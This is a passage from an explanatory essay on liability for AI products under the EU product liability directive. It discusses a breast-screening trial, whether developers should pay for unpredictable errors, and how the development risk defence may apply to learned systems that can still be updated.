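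Supporters of fault liability can reply that a penalty cannot make a developer prevent an error that nobody could predict, and that it may keep useful systems off the market. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists missed about 20 of every 100 cancers with AI and 26 without it. If the software's maker had to pay for all 20, while clinics without AI paid only for careless misses among the 26, screening without AI could be cheaper despite missing more cancers. The cost is also difficult to spread when one fault injures thousands of people, because all the claims arrive together.

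This reply is weaker against the directive than against a rule that makes developers pay for every error, because a missed cancer would not by itself prove that the software was less safe than the public may expect. The directive also includes a "development risk defence", which frees a company from liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence for specific types of product when the public interest justifies it.

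How much the defence protects AI developers will depend on what courts treat as the defect. Developers know that learned systems fail in some situations their tests did not include, even if nobody predicted a particular mistake. The defence will rarely succeed if courts treat that general weakness as the defect, but it could succeed often, at least against the first victims, if they treat each specific failure as a separate defect. The company must show that the defect could not have been discovered at any time while it controlled the product, including the time when it could still send out updates. The defence therefore becomes much harder to use once early incidents have revealed a fault that the company can still correct.
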